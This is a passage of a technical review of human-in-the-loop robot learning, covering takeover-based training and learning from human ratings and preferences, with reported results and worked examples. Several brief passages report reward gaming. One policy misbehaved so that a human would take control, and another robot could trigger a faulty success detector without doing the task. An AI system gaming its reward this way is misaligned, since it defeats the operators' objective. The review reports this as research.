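RLIF penalizes a single step and relies on the critic to pass the penalty back to earlier steps. Expert intervention learning labels a fixed window before each takeover as bad. In Spencer and colleagues' tests with a small car, that window was 15 steps, or about three metres of driving. The method also requires the operator's action to score better than every alternative in the same situation. Because no critic passes the penalty back beyond the window, the car in the traffic example learns to ease off only if the window includes the moment when it should have done so. Otherwise,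 the dataset labels keeping speed at 250 metres as good enough.

The window still helped on a physical one-tenth scale car learning a right-hand turn. HG-DAgger needed 223 steps of human control to avoid collisions, and expert intervention learning needed 311. But HG-DAgger's steering was jerkier, at 0.0217 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.0135 for expert intervention learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues explain that HG-DAgger had learned mostly from recoveries, which are jerky. The good-enough steps taught the car to drive smoothly even though the human wasn't driving during them. An earlier paper, *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020), reports that the car needed about one minute of human control to learn to avoid collisions. The theory also covers operators who only press an emergency stop and never show a better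 action, but the car then learns to avoid trouble without learning to recover from it.

People react late, which causes more trouble for a single penalty. Suppose the car has started braking by the time the driver grabs the wheel. A penalty on that step punishes braking. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with HACO (human-AI copilot optimization), and instead of a constant penalty they use

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the car's action and the driver's action),

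charged only at the first step of a takeover. If the car was accelerating and the driver brakes, the two actions point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If the car was braking gently and the driver brakes harder, the directions agree and the cost is 0. A separate critic carries these costs back to earlier steps. With a constant penalty of 1 instead, the trained car stayed where it started and never moved. That result comes from one run, and HACO differs from RLIF in other ways, but it is a warning about penalizing takeovers when the operator is a person with a reaction time.

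Several recent methods try to allow for the delay. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads a fading penalty over the few steps before a takeover, and stops penalizing after the first few takeovers in a run so that the penalties don't outweigh its reward for success. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models an operator who waits until the robot's accumulated error passes a tolerance, and turns the takeovers into preferences between pairs rather than penalties. *GAINS* (2026) addresses timing that is inconsistent as well as late, which means similar situations can have different results. Its critic estimates a spread of possible outcomes instead of an average, and the robot explores on the pessimistic side.

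### Using the driver's action as well

HACO has no task reward, so the car's incentive to move comes from the driver's actions. At every step of a takeover, the computer records what the car would have done and what the driver did, and the critic learns to rate the driver's action higher. HACO also penalizes takeovers. When Li and colleagues removed this penalty, the car drove straight for the edge of the road. The critic had learned the value of car and driver together, so it gave high ratings to situations in which a good driver was about to take control.

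Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, ran into the same problem in a simpler form. They first tried a reward of +1 for every step under human control, and the policy learned to misbehave constantly so that the human would always drive. Their method, proxy value propagation, assigns values directly instead of rewards. At each step of a takeover, the critic's target is +1 for the driver's action and −1 for the car's overridden action. The ordinary critic update, with no reward term, then spreads these values to all the other recorded steps.

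On simulated roads with keyboard control, a car trained with proxy value propagation reached its destination on 86 per cent of test drives, compared with 97 per cent for a human driver. The success rate was 5 per cent for HG-DAgger and 47 per cent for a reweighted form of cloning from *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*. Without the spreading step, proxy value propagation's success rate fell to 22 per cent, so most of the benefit came from driving steps where the human did not intervene.

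Comparisons between these methods are fragile. In the study that introduced HACO, it succeeded on 83 per cent of test drives with a steering wheel. In the study by Peng and colleagues, which shares three researchers and uses the same simulator, it succeeded on 36 per cent with a steering wheel and none with a gamepad. For the gamepad failures, Peng and colleagues point to the extreme inputs that people give with the stick, which push HACO's unbounded values too far. Most of the comparison methods were run only once, because each run takes up a person's time.

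The methods would draw different lessons from the traffic example. Working through their rules by hand gives the following.

| Method | What it takes from the takeover | What the car learns |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The driver's braking, as an example to copy | Keep speed, then brake hard |
| Expert intervention learning | A fixed stretch before the takeover is bad; the braking is an example | Ease off, if the stretch is long enough |
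| RLIF | A penalty on the step before, which the critic carries back | Ease off |
| HACO | The driver's action is better than the car's; a cost at the first step | Depends on which signal is stronger |
| Proxy value propagation | +1 for the driver's action, −1 for the car's | Keep speed, then brake hard |

The last row may be surprising, since proxy value propagation is also a form of reinforcement learning. Hard braking near the traffic has a value of +1, and the critic update passes part of that value back to keeping speed, which leads to the hard braking. Easing off leads to a quiet stretch of road where the driver never acts, so it gets no value. In a real dataset, other takeovers would change these numbers, but the method is built to imitate the driver. Peng and colleagues assume that people always show the desired action, and acknowledge that poor human driving damages the result. Reinforcement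 learning doesn't exceed the operator's level if its score still comes from the operator's actions.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, keep this assumption and add a cloning term that pulls the policy closer to the human. They tested the resulting method, PVP4Real, on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. Each task took under 15 minutes in all, including about seven minutes of supervision. In a corridor, using raw camera images, the robot avoided a walking person in 90 per cent of 20 trials and made every emergency stop. Plain cloning with the same amount of human data avoided the person in 45 per cent of trials and made 60 per cent of the stops. The four-legged robot also followed a person through a sharp turn in every trial, although training had not included one, while the cloned policy failed every time. Plain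 cloning was the only comparison on the real robots, so the tests can't separate the effect of the value labels from the benefit of practising under supervision.

RLIF needs varied actions to discover easing off, but random exploration makes the car jittery, which participants in the proxy value study found exhausting to supervise. Peng and colleagues therefore removed the randomness. When they put it back in a second driving simulator, the success rate fell from 73 to 20 per cent.

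### How often to step in

If a system learns from the timing of takeovers, the operator's habits affect its training. Spencer and colleagues varied the tolerance of a simulated operator and found that a middle setting worked best. An operator who steps in at every small fault keeps the car out of the varied situations it needs to learn from, while one who rarely steps in gives it almost nothing to learn from. When Li and colleagues asked people to try two styles of takeover with HACO, frequent short takeovers led to an 83 per cent success rate and rare long ones to 40 per cent.

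*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives different advice for robot arms. Once the arm has strayed badly, the operator should leave it alone until the attempt times out, and after five failures in a row should demonstrate the whole task. Leaving the arm alone lets the robot see the consequences of its own mistakes, within safety limits, but a safety driver on a public road can't let a car fail this way.

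The operator's consistency also matters. In a racing game, Spencer and colleagues used a trained network as the operator, and it often gave very different scores to similar situations. Both their method and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice human to have a similar effect.

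## What happens when takeovers are combined with a measure of success?

RLIF doesn't reward arriving sooner, so a nervous driver could teach the car to stay behind a slow lorry. Adding a measure of success, such as a reward for finishing the job, fixes this. Takeovers then no longer have to define the whole objective, and the designers have to decide how to treat the person's action in training.

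Suppose the learning system in the car approaching stationary traffic now receives a penalty of 1 for easing off early and 10 for braking hard at the last moment. The driver takes over and brakes hard. With HIL-SERL, the system would treat the braking as one more experience and learn from the penalties that it was worse than easing off. RECAP would label the braking as good and look for improvements in the rest of the trip. Q-OIL would give the car a bonus for trying hard braking, and the bonus would matter less as takeovers became rare. Several newer methods would estimate how far to trust the driver's braking. Nearly all of this work uses robots that handle objects, where success is easier to judge than on a road.

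### How HIL-SERL uses a correction

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms that work from camera images. Unlike RLIF, which Jianlan Luo and Sergey Levine had also worked on, HIL-SERL takes its reward from a success detector. An operator first steers the arm through the task for about five minutes, which yields roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. The detector is a network trained to tell the two apart, and it generally gets more than 95 per cent of test examples right. During practice, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the detector classifies the task as complete and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for gripper movements in tasks that involve grasping. The remaining errors matter because a robot can learn to trigger a faulty detector without doing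 the task.

The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the arm is stuck or about to reach a position it can't recover from.

Training uses two data stores. The demonstration store holds the demonstrations and every corrective step. The practice store holds everything that happened during practice, including the same corrective steps. Each batch that trains the critic draws half of its steps from each store. Suppose there are 3,000 demonstration steps, 2,000 corrective steps and 28,000 steps that the robot took by itself. Corrections are then 6 per cent of the data, but they make up nearly a quarter of a 200-step batch, with about 40 coming from the demonstration store and 7 from the practice store.

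This affects how often the critic looks at a correction and has no effect on the score it gives. For every step, whoever took it, the estimate Q(s, a) moves towards

r + γ·Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the robot's current policy would do there. The value of a corrective action is therefore the reward to expect if the person acts for one step and the robot then carries on. The policy moves towards actions that the critic rates highly, with a small incentive to keep its actions varied. Nothing in its objective rewards resemblance to the person. If a clumsy nudge leads nowhere, the critic gives it a low value and the robot has no reason to repeat it.

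The discount also rewards finishing quickly. With γ = 0.99, a success 100 steps away is worth 0.37 now, and one 50 steps away is worth 0.61. Cloning does not favor speed, because it copies slow and fast demonstrations alike.

### Faster than whom?

The results cover 13 tasks, from pushing a memory card into a motherboard to knocking one block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. For 11 of them, the comparison policy was HG-DAgger, which trained on the same number of episodes with a comparable number of takeovers. Each policy had 100 attempts at each task, apart from a complete shelf assembly with 10. Six of the tasks, and the averages, look like this:

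| Task | Training time | Success, cloning | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds, cloning | Seconds, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Clip a cable in place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard part | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
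| Flip an object in a pan | 1 hour | 46% | 100% | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average | | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

The cloning average of 49.7 per cent excludes the complete shelf assembly, where the clone succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and HIL-SERL succeeded in all 10. Including it would lower the average to 46.6 per cent. A method that succeeds in all of 100 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 3 per cent.

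The human input was nearly equal, so most of the gap must come from how the two methods used it. Takeovers mattered more on some tasks than on others. Luo, Xu and colleagues removed the corrections on three tasks and gave the system 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20. Success fell from 100 to 48 per cent on the memory card and to zero on the dashboard, but stayed at 100 on the pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the system scored zero on all three tasks. The Jenga robot never had live corrections, because a person cannot usefully take over a whip in mid-swing. It started from 30 demonstrations and reached 100 per cent, compared with 8 for cloning. That result is evidence for learning from a reward, but it does not test takeovers.

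The paper describes the speed as "superhuman" on almost all tasks, but it reports a comparison with cloned policies, and the results table has no column for a person. A clone can easily be slower than the person it copies, because it hesitates or needs a second try. The drop from 9.6 seconds with cloning to 5.4 with reinforcement learning therefore shows that reinforcement learning removed slowness that cloning had either copied from the operator or added. It doesn't show whether the policy is faster than a practised operator using the same 3D mouse, which would be simple to test.

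The robot's behaviour after a bad grasp is a more convincing sign that it went beyond its lessons. When plugging in a USB cable, it learned to let go of the connector and pick it up again if the grip was wrong for the insertion. When experimenters forced the grippers open in the dashboard task, the arms grasped the part again and carried on. Luo, Xu and colleagues credit this to the robot's own practice, although the demonstrations or corrections may have included some regrasping.

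HIL-SERL does depend on how people take over. The HIL-SERL paper warns against long takeovers that repeatedly carry the task through to success, because they make the critic's estimates too high, especially early in training, and can make training unstable. This probably happens because the critic has to estimate the value of positions in which the policy has never acted. Suppose a robot left alone in a jammed position would finish the job one time in ten, so the position is worth about 0.1. The operator takes over there ten times and finishes every time. The critic's update depends on the actions the *policy* would take in the later positions, but the critic has only the operator's successful actions to learn from there. The resulting high estimates raise the estimated value of the jammed position, so the robot has little reason to avoid it. A short correction hands the arm back early, so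 the critic also learns from what the robot does next.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, point to the same flaw in Max-Q, a method whose critic learns from recorded results. A rescue raises the estimated value of the mistakes that came before it. The operators of HIL-SERL began with long takeovers when the robot performed very poorly, and switched to shorter ones as it improved. On the plotted tasks, the share of time under human control eventually fell to zero with HIL-SERL but not with HG-DAgger.

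### RECAP labels every correction as good

Amin and colleagues used a method called RECAP to train π*0.6, the model that folds laundry and makes espresso. π*0.6 is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Training such a network directly to choose the actions a critic scores highest is difficult, so RECAP turns the critic's scores into labels and trains the model on them with a form of imitation.

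Because each step costs 1, the critic in effect predicts how many steps remain. For a stretch of N steps, the advantage is

A = (sum of the N rewards) + V(afterwards) − V(before).

Suppose the critic predicts that folding a shirt will take 100 more steps. The robot acts for 50 steps, and the critic then predicts 40 more. The advantage is −50 − 40 + 100 = +10, so the robot has saved ten steps compared with the usual progress. If the critic had predicted 70 more, the advantage would have been −20. Actions whose advantage passes a threshold get the label "positive", and the rest get "negative". Each task has its own threshold, which depends on the spread of the critic's predictions.

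The model receives the label as a few extra words in its instruction. It trains on all the actions, good and bad, and learns which kind goes with which label. During deployment it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that the critic rated well. The researchers compared this with a method that gives better actions more weight in cloning, which reached a reasonable success rate from the same data but worked much more slowly.

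RECAP labels every correction positive, without applying the threshold to the critic's estimate. The system therefore copies the operator during a takeover and can improve on the operator everywhere else. Amin and colleagues write that taking over disrupts the task, and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle things such as overall speed. In their view, corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would struggle to find, while the robot's own practice refines the details.

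In some of their experiments, the robots improved through practice alone, without any corrections. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they learned from two rounds of 300 attempts. The success rate passed 90 per cent after one round, and *throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, rose by 50 per cent over the two. In a stricter test, which required a T-shirt's collar to face upwards, the robot reached a 97 per cent success rate after two rounds of 600 attempts.

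Training the robot to assemble cardboard boxes used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers in each round. Throughput fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. For espresso and a varied laundry pile, throughput more than doubled and failures roughly halved. The baseline in each case was the same model after training on demonstrations, so these figures, like HIL-SERL's, show improvement over an earlier robot. The box experiment also can't show how much the always-good label contributed, because each round added both practice and corrections.

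A weakness in the critic may matter more. RECAP's reward doesn't register takeovers, so a run rescued by an operator counts as a success that took a little longer, and the critic may rate the robot's fumbling before the rescue too highly. This is the same long-takeover problem, and RECAP trains on whole rescued runs by design.

### A bonus that fades

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people's corrections are often worse than their demonstrations but still tend to point in a useful direction. Q-OIL builds on this finding by adding a fixed bonus b to the reward for every step a person takes, so that the robot tries similar actions early on. The task reward then determines whether those actions were good.

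This goes wrong with an ordinary critic, for the same reason that Peng's car misbehaved so that the human would drive. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1, the bonus is 0.1 per step and a takeover lasts ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the bonuses add up to about 0.95 when discounted back to the step before the takeover. Causing a takeover would then be worth almost as much as finishing the task.

Q-OIL therefore keeps two critics. The *task critic* learns from the task reward alone. The *optimistic critic* moves its estimate towards

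r + b + γ·Q_task(s′, a′),

where b is zero unless the person was in control. Its view of the future comes from the task critic, which has never seen a bonus. A corrective step gains 0.1 once, and the fumble before it gains nothing. The policy follows the optimistic critic, and a light cloning term pulls it towards the corrective actions as well. In a toy test on a 20 × 20 grid, a single critic spread the bonus over every square the learner had visited, and the learner got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version also kept its success rate while the researchers varied the bonus fifty-fold.

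The bonus fades because training samples at random from all stored steps, and corrections become a smaller share of them as people take over less often. If people control a fifth of the first 5,000 steps and none of the next 45,000, corrections fall from one stored step in five to one in fifty. Teegavarapu and colleagues conclude that the optimistic critic ends up matching the task critic and leaves no lasting bias. This is only roughly true, because a stored correction keeps its bonus however rarely it is sampled, and the cloning term has a fixed weight.

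Q-OIL was tested with real supervisors in three settings. In simulation, four people each supervised six methods on two tasks, for a total of 48 runs. Each run lasted 8,000 steps for lifting an object or 12,000 for moving a can. Q-OIL did best and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger made some progress, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the budget. On a real arm that put a pen in a bowl, unbuttoned a shirt and inserted a peg, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50 per cent higher than the other methods', with almost 30 per cent less human effort. One person supervised all the runs on the real arm.

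The third setting used two arms and a pretrained vision-language-action model that Q-OIL learned to adjust. The comparison method combines cloning with reinforcement learning and is the same as Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, so comparing the two isolates the bonus well. In the first task, the robot had to pick up a bottle, stretch open the side pocket of a backpack and push the bottle in. Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts and the comparison method in none, although both had become good at picking up the bottle. In the second task, the robot poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker, and Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the comparison method. People were in control for 18 per cent of Q-OIL's training steps on the bag task and 11 per cent on the coffee task, compared with 25 and 24 per cent for the comparison method. Chance variation between attempts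 could explain the difference in success on the coffee task, but the difference on the bag task is too large for that. Each figure appears to come from one training run, so a lucky run remains possible in both cases.

### How far to trust each correction

HIL-SERL gives corrections no special credit, RECAP gives them full credit, and Q-OIL gives all of them the same temporary credit. Some other methods let the credit vary, and differ mainly in what they use to judge quality.

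The balance between imitating people and maximizing reward can depend on how consistent people are. SiLRI, the method in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, learns a model of what people do in each situation and how much they vary. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *BEE* that SiLRI uses this model to set the balance for each situation. They object that a single setting per situation is too coarse, because a person may be precise in one direction and careless in another. On a task where a robot plugs in a phone charger, they measured the corrections to the seven joints of one arm and found that the spread was about three times as large for the least consistent joint as for the most consistent.

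BEE starts from a frozen vision-language-action model that proposes a movement. A second network learns how a person would change that proposal and how uncertain the change is for each joint. The policy then looks for the highest value under the constraint

average over joints of (a − c)²/σ² ≤ 0.3,

where a is the policy's movement for a joint, c the predicted correction and σ its uncertainty. If σ is 0.05 for a steady joint and 0.15 for a loose one, a departure of 0.1 counts as 4 on the first and 0.44 on the second. The robot has to follow people closely where they agree and can experiment where they don't.

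Across three real tasks and one simulated task, BEE averaged 91.2 per cent success. RLT, which refines the same frozen model but stores a correction as if it had been the model's own proposal, averaged 57.5 per cent. On the charger task, imitating the operators with plain DAgger lowered the starting model's success from 90 to 63 per cent, while BEE reached 100. The principle has an obvious weakness, though, because people can be consistently wrong. If every driver brakes late in the same way, BEE would constrain the car most strongly to late braking.

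Quality can also come from the critic. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store the person's action together with the robot action it replaced. Training pulls the policy towards the one and away from the other, with a strength set by a gate between 0 and 1. In situations where a person stepped in, the target for the gate is

sigmoid(Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, current policy's action)),

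where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal values give 0.5, a lead of 2 for the person gives 0.88, and a lead of 2 for the robot gives 0.12. As the robot overtakes its teacher in some situation, the old correction there loses influence. With a reward of 1 for success, however, values stay roughly between 0 and 1, so the target can only range from about 0.27 to 0.73. The gate turns the person's influence up and down but never quite off. Elsewhere, a separate term pushes it towards zero.

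Mo and colleagues compared final success rates on three real tasks, without a person to help:

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

On the bell, fixing the gate at 0.5 reduced OHP-RL to 76 per cent, and dropping the task reward reduced it to 34. In the most useful test, on the sandbag, operators steered the arm only away from danger instead of back towards a good path. SiLRI fell from 66 to 30 per cent and OHP-RL from 68 to 52. Safety drivers often only steer away from danger too, so this test represents takeovers on the road better than the main results do.

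*ROVE* (2026) disputes RECAP's label. It uses humanoid robots with many-jointed hands, whose operators wear a headset and control the whole body through motion capture. Even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or spend a while adapting when they take over. HG-DAgger, which copies all of this, did worse than the model had done before training on any corrections. ROVE splits each rescued run into the robot's part, the operator's adaptation and the recovery, and puts a penalty of −500 at the end of the adaptation. The critic learns that the robot's mistake and the operator's fumbling lead to failure, so neither gets undeserved credit for the rescue. ROVE then uses the critic to judge the operator's recovery by the same threshold as any other action.

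ROVE's critic is also deliberately optimistic. Suppose half of the recorded runs from some position finish in 40 steps, for a value of −40, and the other half fail, for a value of −500. An ordinary critic learns the average, −270. ROVE weights results above its estimate more heavily than those below. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate is −86, closer to what a good recovery achieves. If the good runs were only lucky, this estimate is too high.

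Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45 to 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 per cent at putting bread in a toaster. On average, it outperformed a version of RECAP on the same robot. There is less evidence for placing the penalty after the adaptation. With other settings equal, moving it to the start of the takeover lowered success from 13 to 10 of 20 attempts.

ReF-HIL uses people's actions to set a boundary for the policy. One network learns how close any possible action is to what people have done in that situation, and this defines a "fence" around a reference action learned from successful human runs. Inside the fence, the policy follows the critic with no penalty for differing from the person. Outside it, an action's value drops with its distance from the reference. A separate critic, trained on people's successful runs, sets a minimum value for the reference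 action, so that the main critic doesn't undervalue good human behaviour before it has enough data. On five real tasks, the robot first reached 90 per cent success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished between 91.7 and 100 per cent. The fence speeds up learning by ruling out actions, but these can include good actions that people never took. If a driver only ever braked behind stopped lorries, changing lanes would probably fall outside the fence.

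All of these methods treat the measure of success as correct. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, instead assume that the reward and the corrections are both flawed, but probably in different situations, so each can repair some of the other's errors. In their method, ICoPro, a person reviews recorded clips and may mark one step in a clip with a better action. Training then pushes the critic to rate that action above every alternative by at least a set margin. For example, if the margin is 0.5 and the critic rates braking at 2.5 and the marked lane change at 2.0, the error is 2.5 + 0.5 − 2.0 = 1. The error reaches zero once the lane change leads by 0.5.

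Ordinary reinforcement learning on the imperfect reward then spreads this change to earlier situations, and can also counteract a bad correction. Jiang and colleagues report that, in Atari games and simulated motorway driving, the combination matched people's preferences better and learned from less data than the methods they compared it with. A person doesn't have to take control, which suits cases where the reviewer can't operate the machine in real time. But the clips show only what the robot did, so they don't show whether the marked action would have worked.

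### Why the rankings disagree

HIL-SERL appears in most of these studies, so it shows how little a ranking carries over from one to the next.

| Who tested HIL-SERL | Tasks | Training allowed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo, Xu and colleagues | 13 real tasks | Mostly 1 to 2.5 hours each, at most 6 | 100% on all |
| Mo and colleagues | Bell, ball and sandbag | Same length for every task | 98%, 36% and 16% |
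| Teegavarapu and colleagues | 2 simulated tasks | 8,000 and 12,000 steps | Failed to learn |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hanging a snack packet and placing a bowl | 90 and 45 episodes | 0% on both |

The training budget explains much of this. At ReF-HIL's rate of ten decisions a second, 8,000 steps take about 13 minutes of robot time, while every task in the original HIL-SERL study took at least an hour. HIL-SERL might have succeeded with more training. The competing methods did achieve some successes on one real task when Teegavarapu and colleagues ran them for longer.

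Zhao and colleagues also gave every method the same number of episodes, but BEE began with a model already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of the task. HIL-SERL and SiLRI, in keeping with their original designs, had to learn a control policy from nothing, on jobs that take up to a minute, and the operator was in control more than 90 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy needs far more episodes. The 0 per cent success of HIL-SERL and SiLRI therefore shows that a pretrained model helps when robot time is scarce, but not whether BEE makes better use of a correction than SiLRI does. The ablations, which change one part of BEE at a time, are better evidence for that. Replacing the joint-by-joint constraint with a single one made no difference to success on the charger but lowered it considerably on the snack packet.

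Results also depend on the operator. Luo, Xu and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore, so HIL-SERL does worse with an operator who intervenes too much. Mo and colleagues' sandbag test showed that SiLRI is even more sensitive to the operator. With simulated operators, results depend on when the simulation intervenes. When Teegavarapu and colleagues had an artificial supervisor step in at random moments, HIL-SERL improved. When the supervisor reacted to single bad actions, HIL-SERL did worse and HG-DAgger did well. The ranking of six methods matched the ranking from four real people only when the supervisor stepped in after progress stalled. That perfect match is encouraging, but it covers only six methods, four people and two tasks.

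In all of these papers, the researchers compared their own method with others, and theirs came first or level with the best. They had usually spent months tuning it, while the rival methods were often reconstructions. Zhao and colleagues had to rewrite RLT because no public code existed, and Mo and colleagues changed the value targets in proxy value propagation to suit their rewards. None of this implies bad faith, and in the OHP-RL tests SiLRI came within two points on the sandbag and tied on the bell. The studies don't agree on a ranking of the newer methods, but they do agree that, given a usable success signal, either a pretrained model or enough practice, and the same human corrections, systems that judged the corrections by results did better than systems that copied them.

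## Can people teach what they can judge but not do?

The methods in the last section needed a success signal and a person who could do the task, if only clumsily. Often neither is available. Few people could steer a jointed robot through a backflip, and no sensor can measure whether a summary is good, but most people can tell a good backflip or summary from a bad one. With evaluative feedback, the person supplies only that judgement. The system learns to predict the person's scores and then searches for behaviour that scores higher.

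In *Deep TAMER* (2017), Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues asked nine people to train a program to play the Atari game Bowling. Each person played two games, practised giving feedback, and then spent 15 minutes watching a new program and rating its play, which produced about 1,000 ratings. Six of the nine trained a program that outscored them. On average, the programs overtook their trainers after about seven minutes and a professional games tester after 15. Two games are a rough measure of skill, and the study covered only Bowling. But the trainers never demonstrated a shot, so the programs can't have learned by copying them.

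### Scoring one action at a time

The Bowling program extends TAMER, an earlier method that Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer watches the system act and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The system learns a function H(s, a), its estimate of the feedback for action a in situation s. After each judgement, the system moves its estimate part of the way towards the trainer's score. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

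TAMER doesn't add up future rewards, because it assumes that the trainer has already considered the consequences. For example, an instructor who disapproves of a lane change is usually objecting to where it would lead. The system therefore treats the score as a judgment of the action's overall value, much like Q(s, a).

People take time to react, so TAMER spreads each judgement over the actions that probably prompted it. In Bowling, trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw. Warnell and colleagues gave equal weight to everything that happened between about 0.2 and 4 seconds before the judgement. This worked better than a weighting that assumed quicker reactions.

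TAMER can explore without making random moves. If the trainer keeps disapproving of the action the system rates highest, that action's rating falls below another's, and the system tries the other action. Knox and Stone note that this isn't enough when the trainer doesn't know about an action or can't tell how good it is. For example, a trainer who is content with gentle braking behind a stopped lorry would never prompt the car to try the left lane.

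### When the praise tapers off

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares, and scored each step from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, one group saw it walk through the forbidden squares, another saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the third round, all three groups saw the detour. Its first step scored about +10 on average from people who had seen the dog cross the forbidden squares, −18 from people who had already seen the detour twice, and −11 from people who had seen the best route.

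MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH around this pattern. It treats feedback as an advantage, meaning how much better or worse an action is than the learner's current behavior on average. Suppose three ways of merging are worth 2, 6 and 10. If the learner nearly always makes the worst merge, the middle one has an advantage of about +4 and deserves praise. Once the learner nearly always makes the best merge, the middle one has an advantage of about −4 and deserves criticism. The best merge now has an advantage of about 0, so a sensible trainer stops commenting on it.

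COACH makes the action the system has just taken more or less likely, in proportion to the feedback, so any praise strengthens the action. Both COACH and TAMER ignore silence, TAMER on the grounds that the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The two methods differ when the praise gets weaker. Suppose TAMER estimates the trainer's feedback as 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward. The robot correctly stays still, and the trainer gives a mild +1. If each update closes 60 per cent of the gap between the estimate and the actual feedback, the estimate for staying still falls to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6. That is below the 3 for moving forward, so the mild praise for staying still makes the robot move forward next.

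MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real wheeled robot, which moved off after a single reward that was weaker than the earlier ones. A third possibility is to treat feedback as an ordinary reward to collect, in which case silence counts as zero:

| How the system reads feedback | Weak praise after strong praise | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| As a reward to collect | The action's value falls | The value falls further |
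| As the action's value (TAMER) | The estimate falls | No change |
| As an advantage (COACH) | The action becomes more likely | No change |

COACH taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that combined several skills. One of the researchers did the training, so the comparison is informal. A drawback of COACH's interpretation of feedback is that stored judgements go out of date. Early praise for a mediocre merge would push a skilled learner back towards it if the system trained on that praise again later. The Bowling program, which treats feedback as value, learned from each stored rating many times.

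### Turning choices into a reward

Rating every action is tiring, and people are inconsistent about absolute scores. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of a system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A network called a *reward model* gives every step a reward r̂, and the model predicts that a person will prefer clip 1 with probability

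P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over each clip. This is the exponential rule for choices from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, with β set to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible.

Suppose the network gives clip 1 a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is e² ÷ (e² + e¹), or about 73 per cent. If the person chooses clip 1, training widens the gap a little. If the person chooses clip 2, training narrows the gap with an adjustment almost three times as strong, because the prediction was further off. If people choose clip 1 nine times out of ten, the gap settles at ln 9, or about 2.2. Adding 10 to both totals would not change the prediction, so the researchers rescale the rewards before using them. They also assume that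 people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so the model never predicts a choice with certainty.

Reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the predicted rewards. As the policy trains, people compare new clips of its behaviour, and the reward model learns from their answers. People judged less than 1 per cent of the system's experience, because the reward model scored the rest.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Nobody had demonstrated a backflip or written a formula for one. The researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the result by eye. On eight standard simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons came close to training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed. When real people gave the feedback, the system never got past the first level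 of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Its reward model had been trained only on comparisons of early, clumsy play. For much the same reason, interactive imitation learning collects labels in the situations the learner reaches.

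### Learning from ranked attempts

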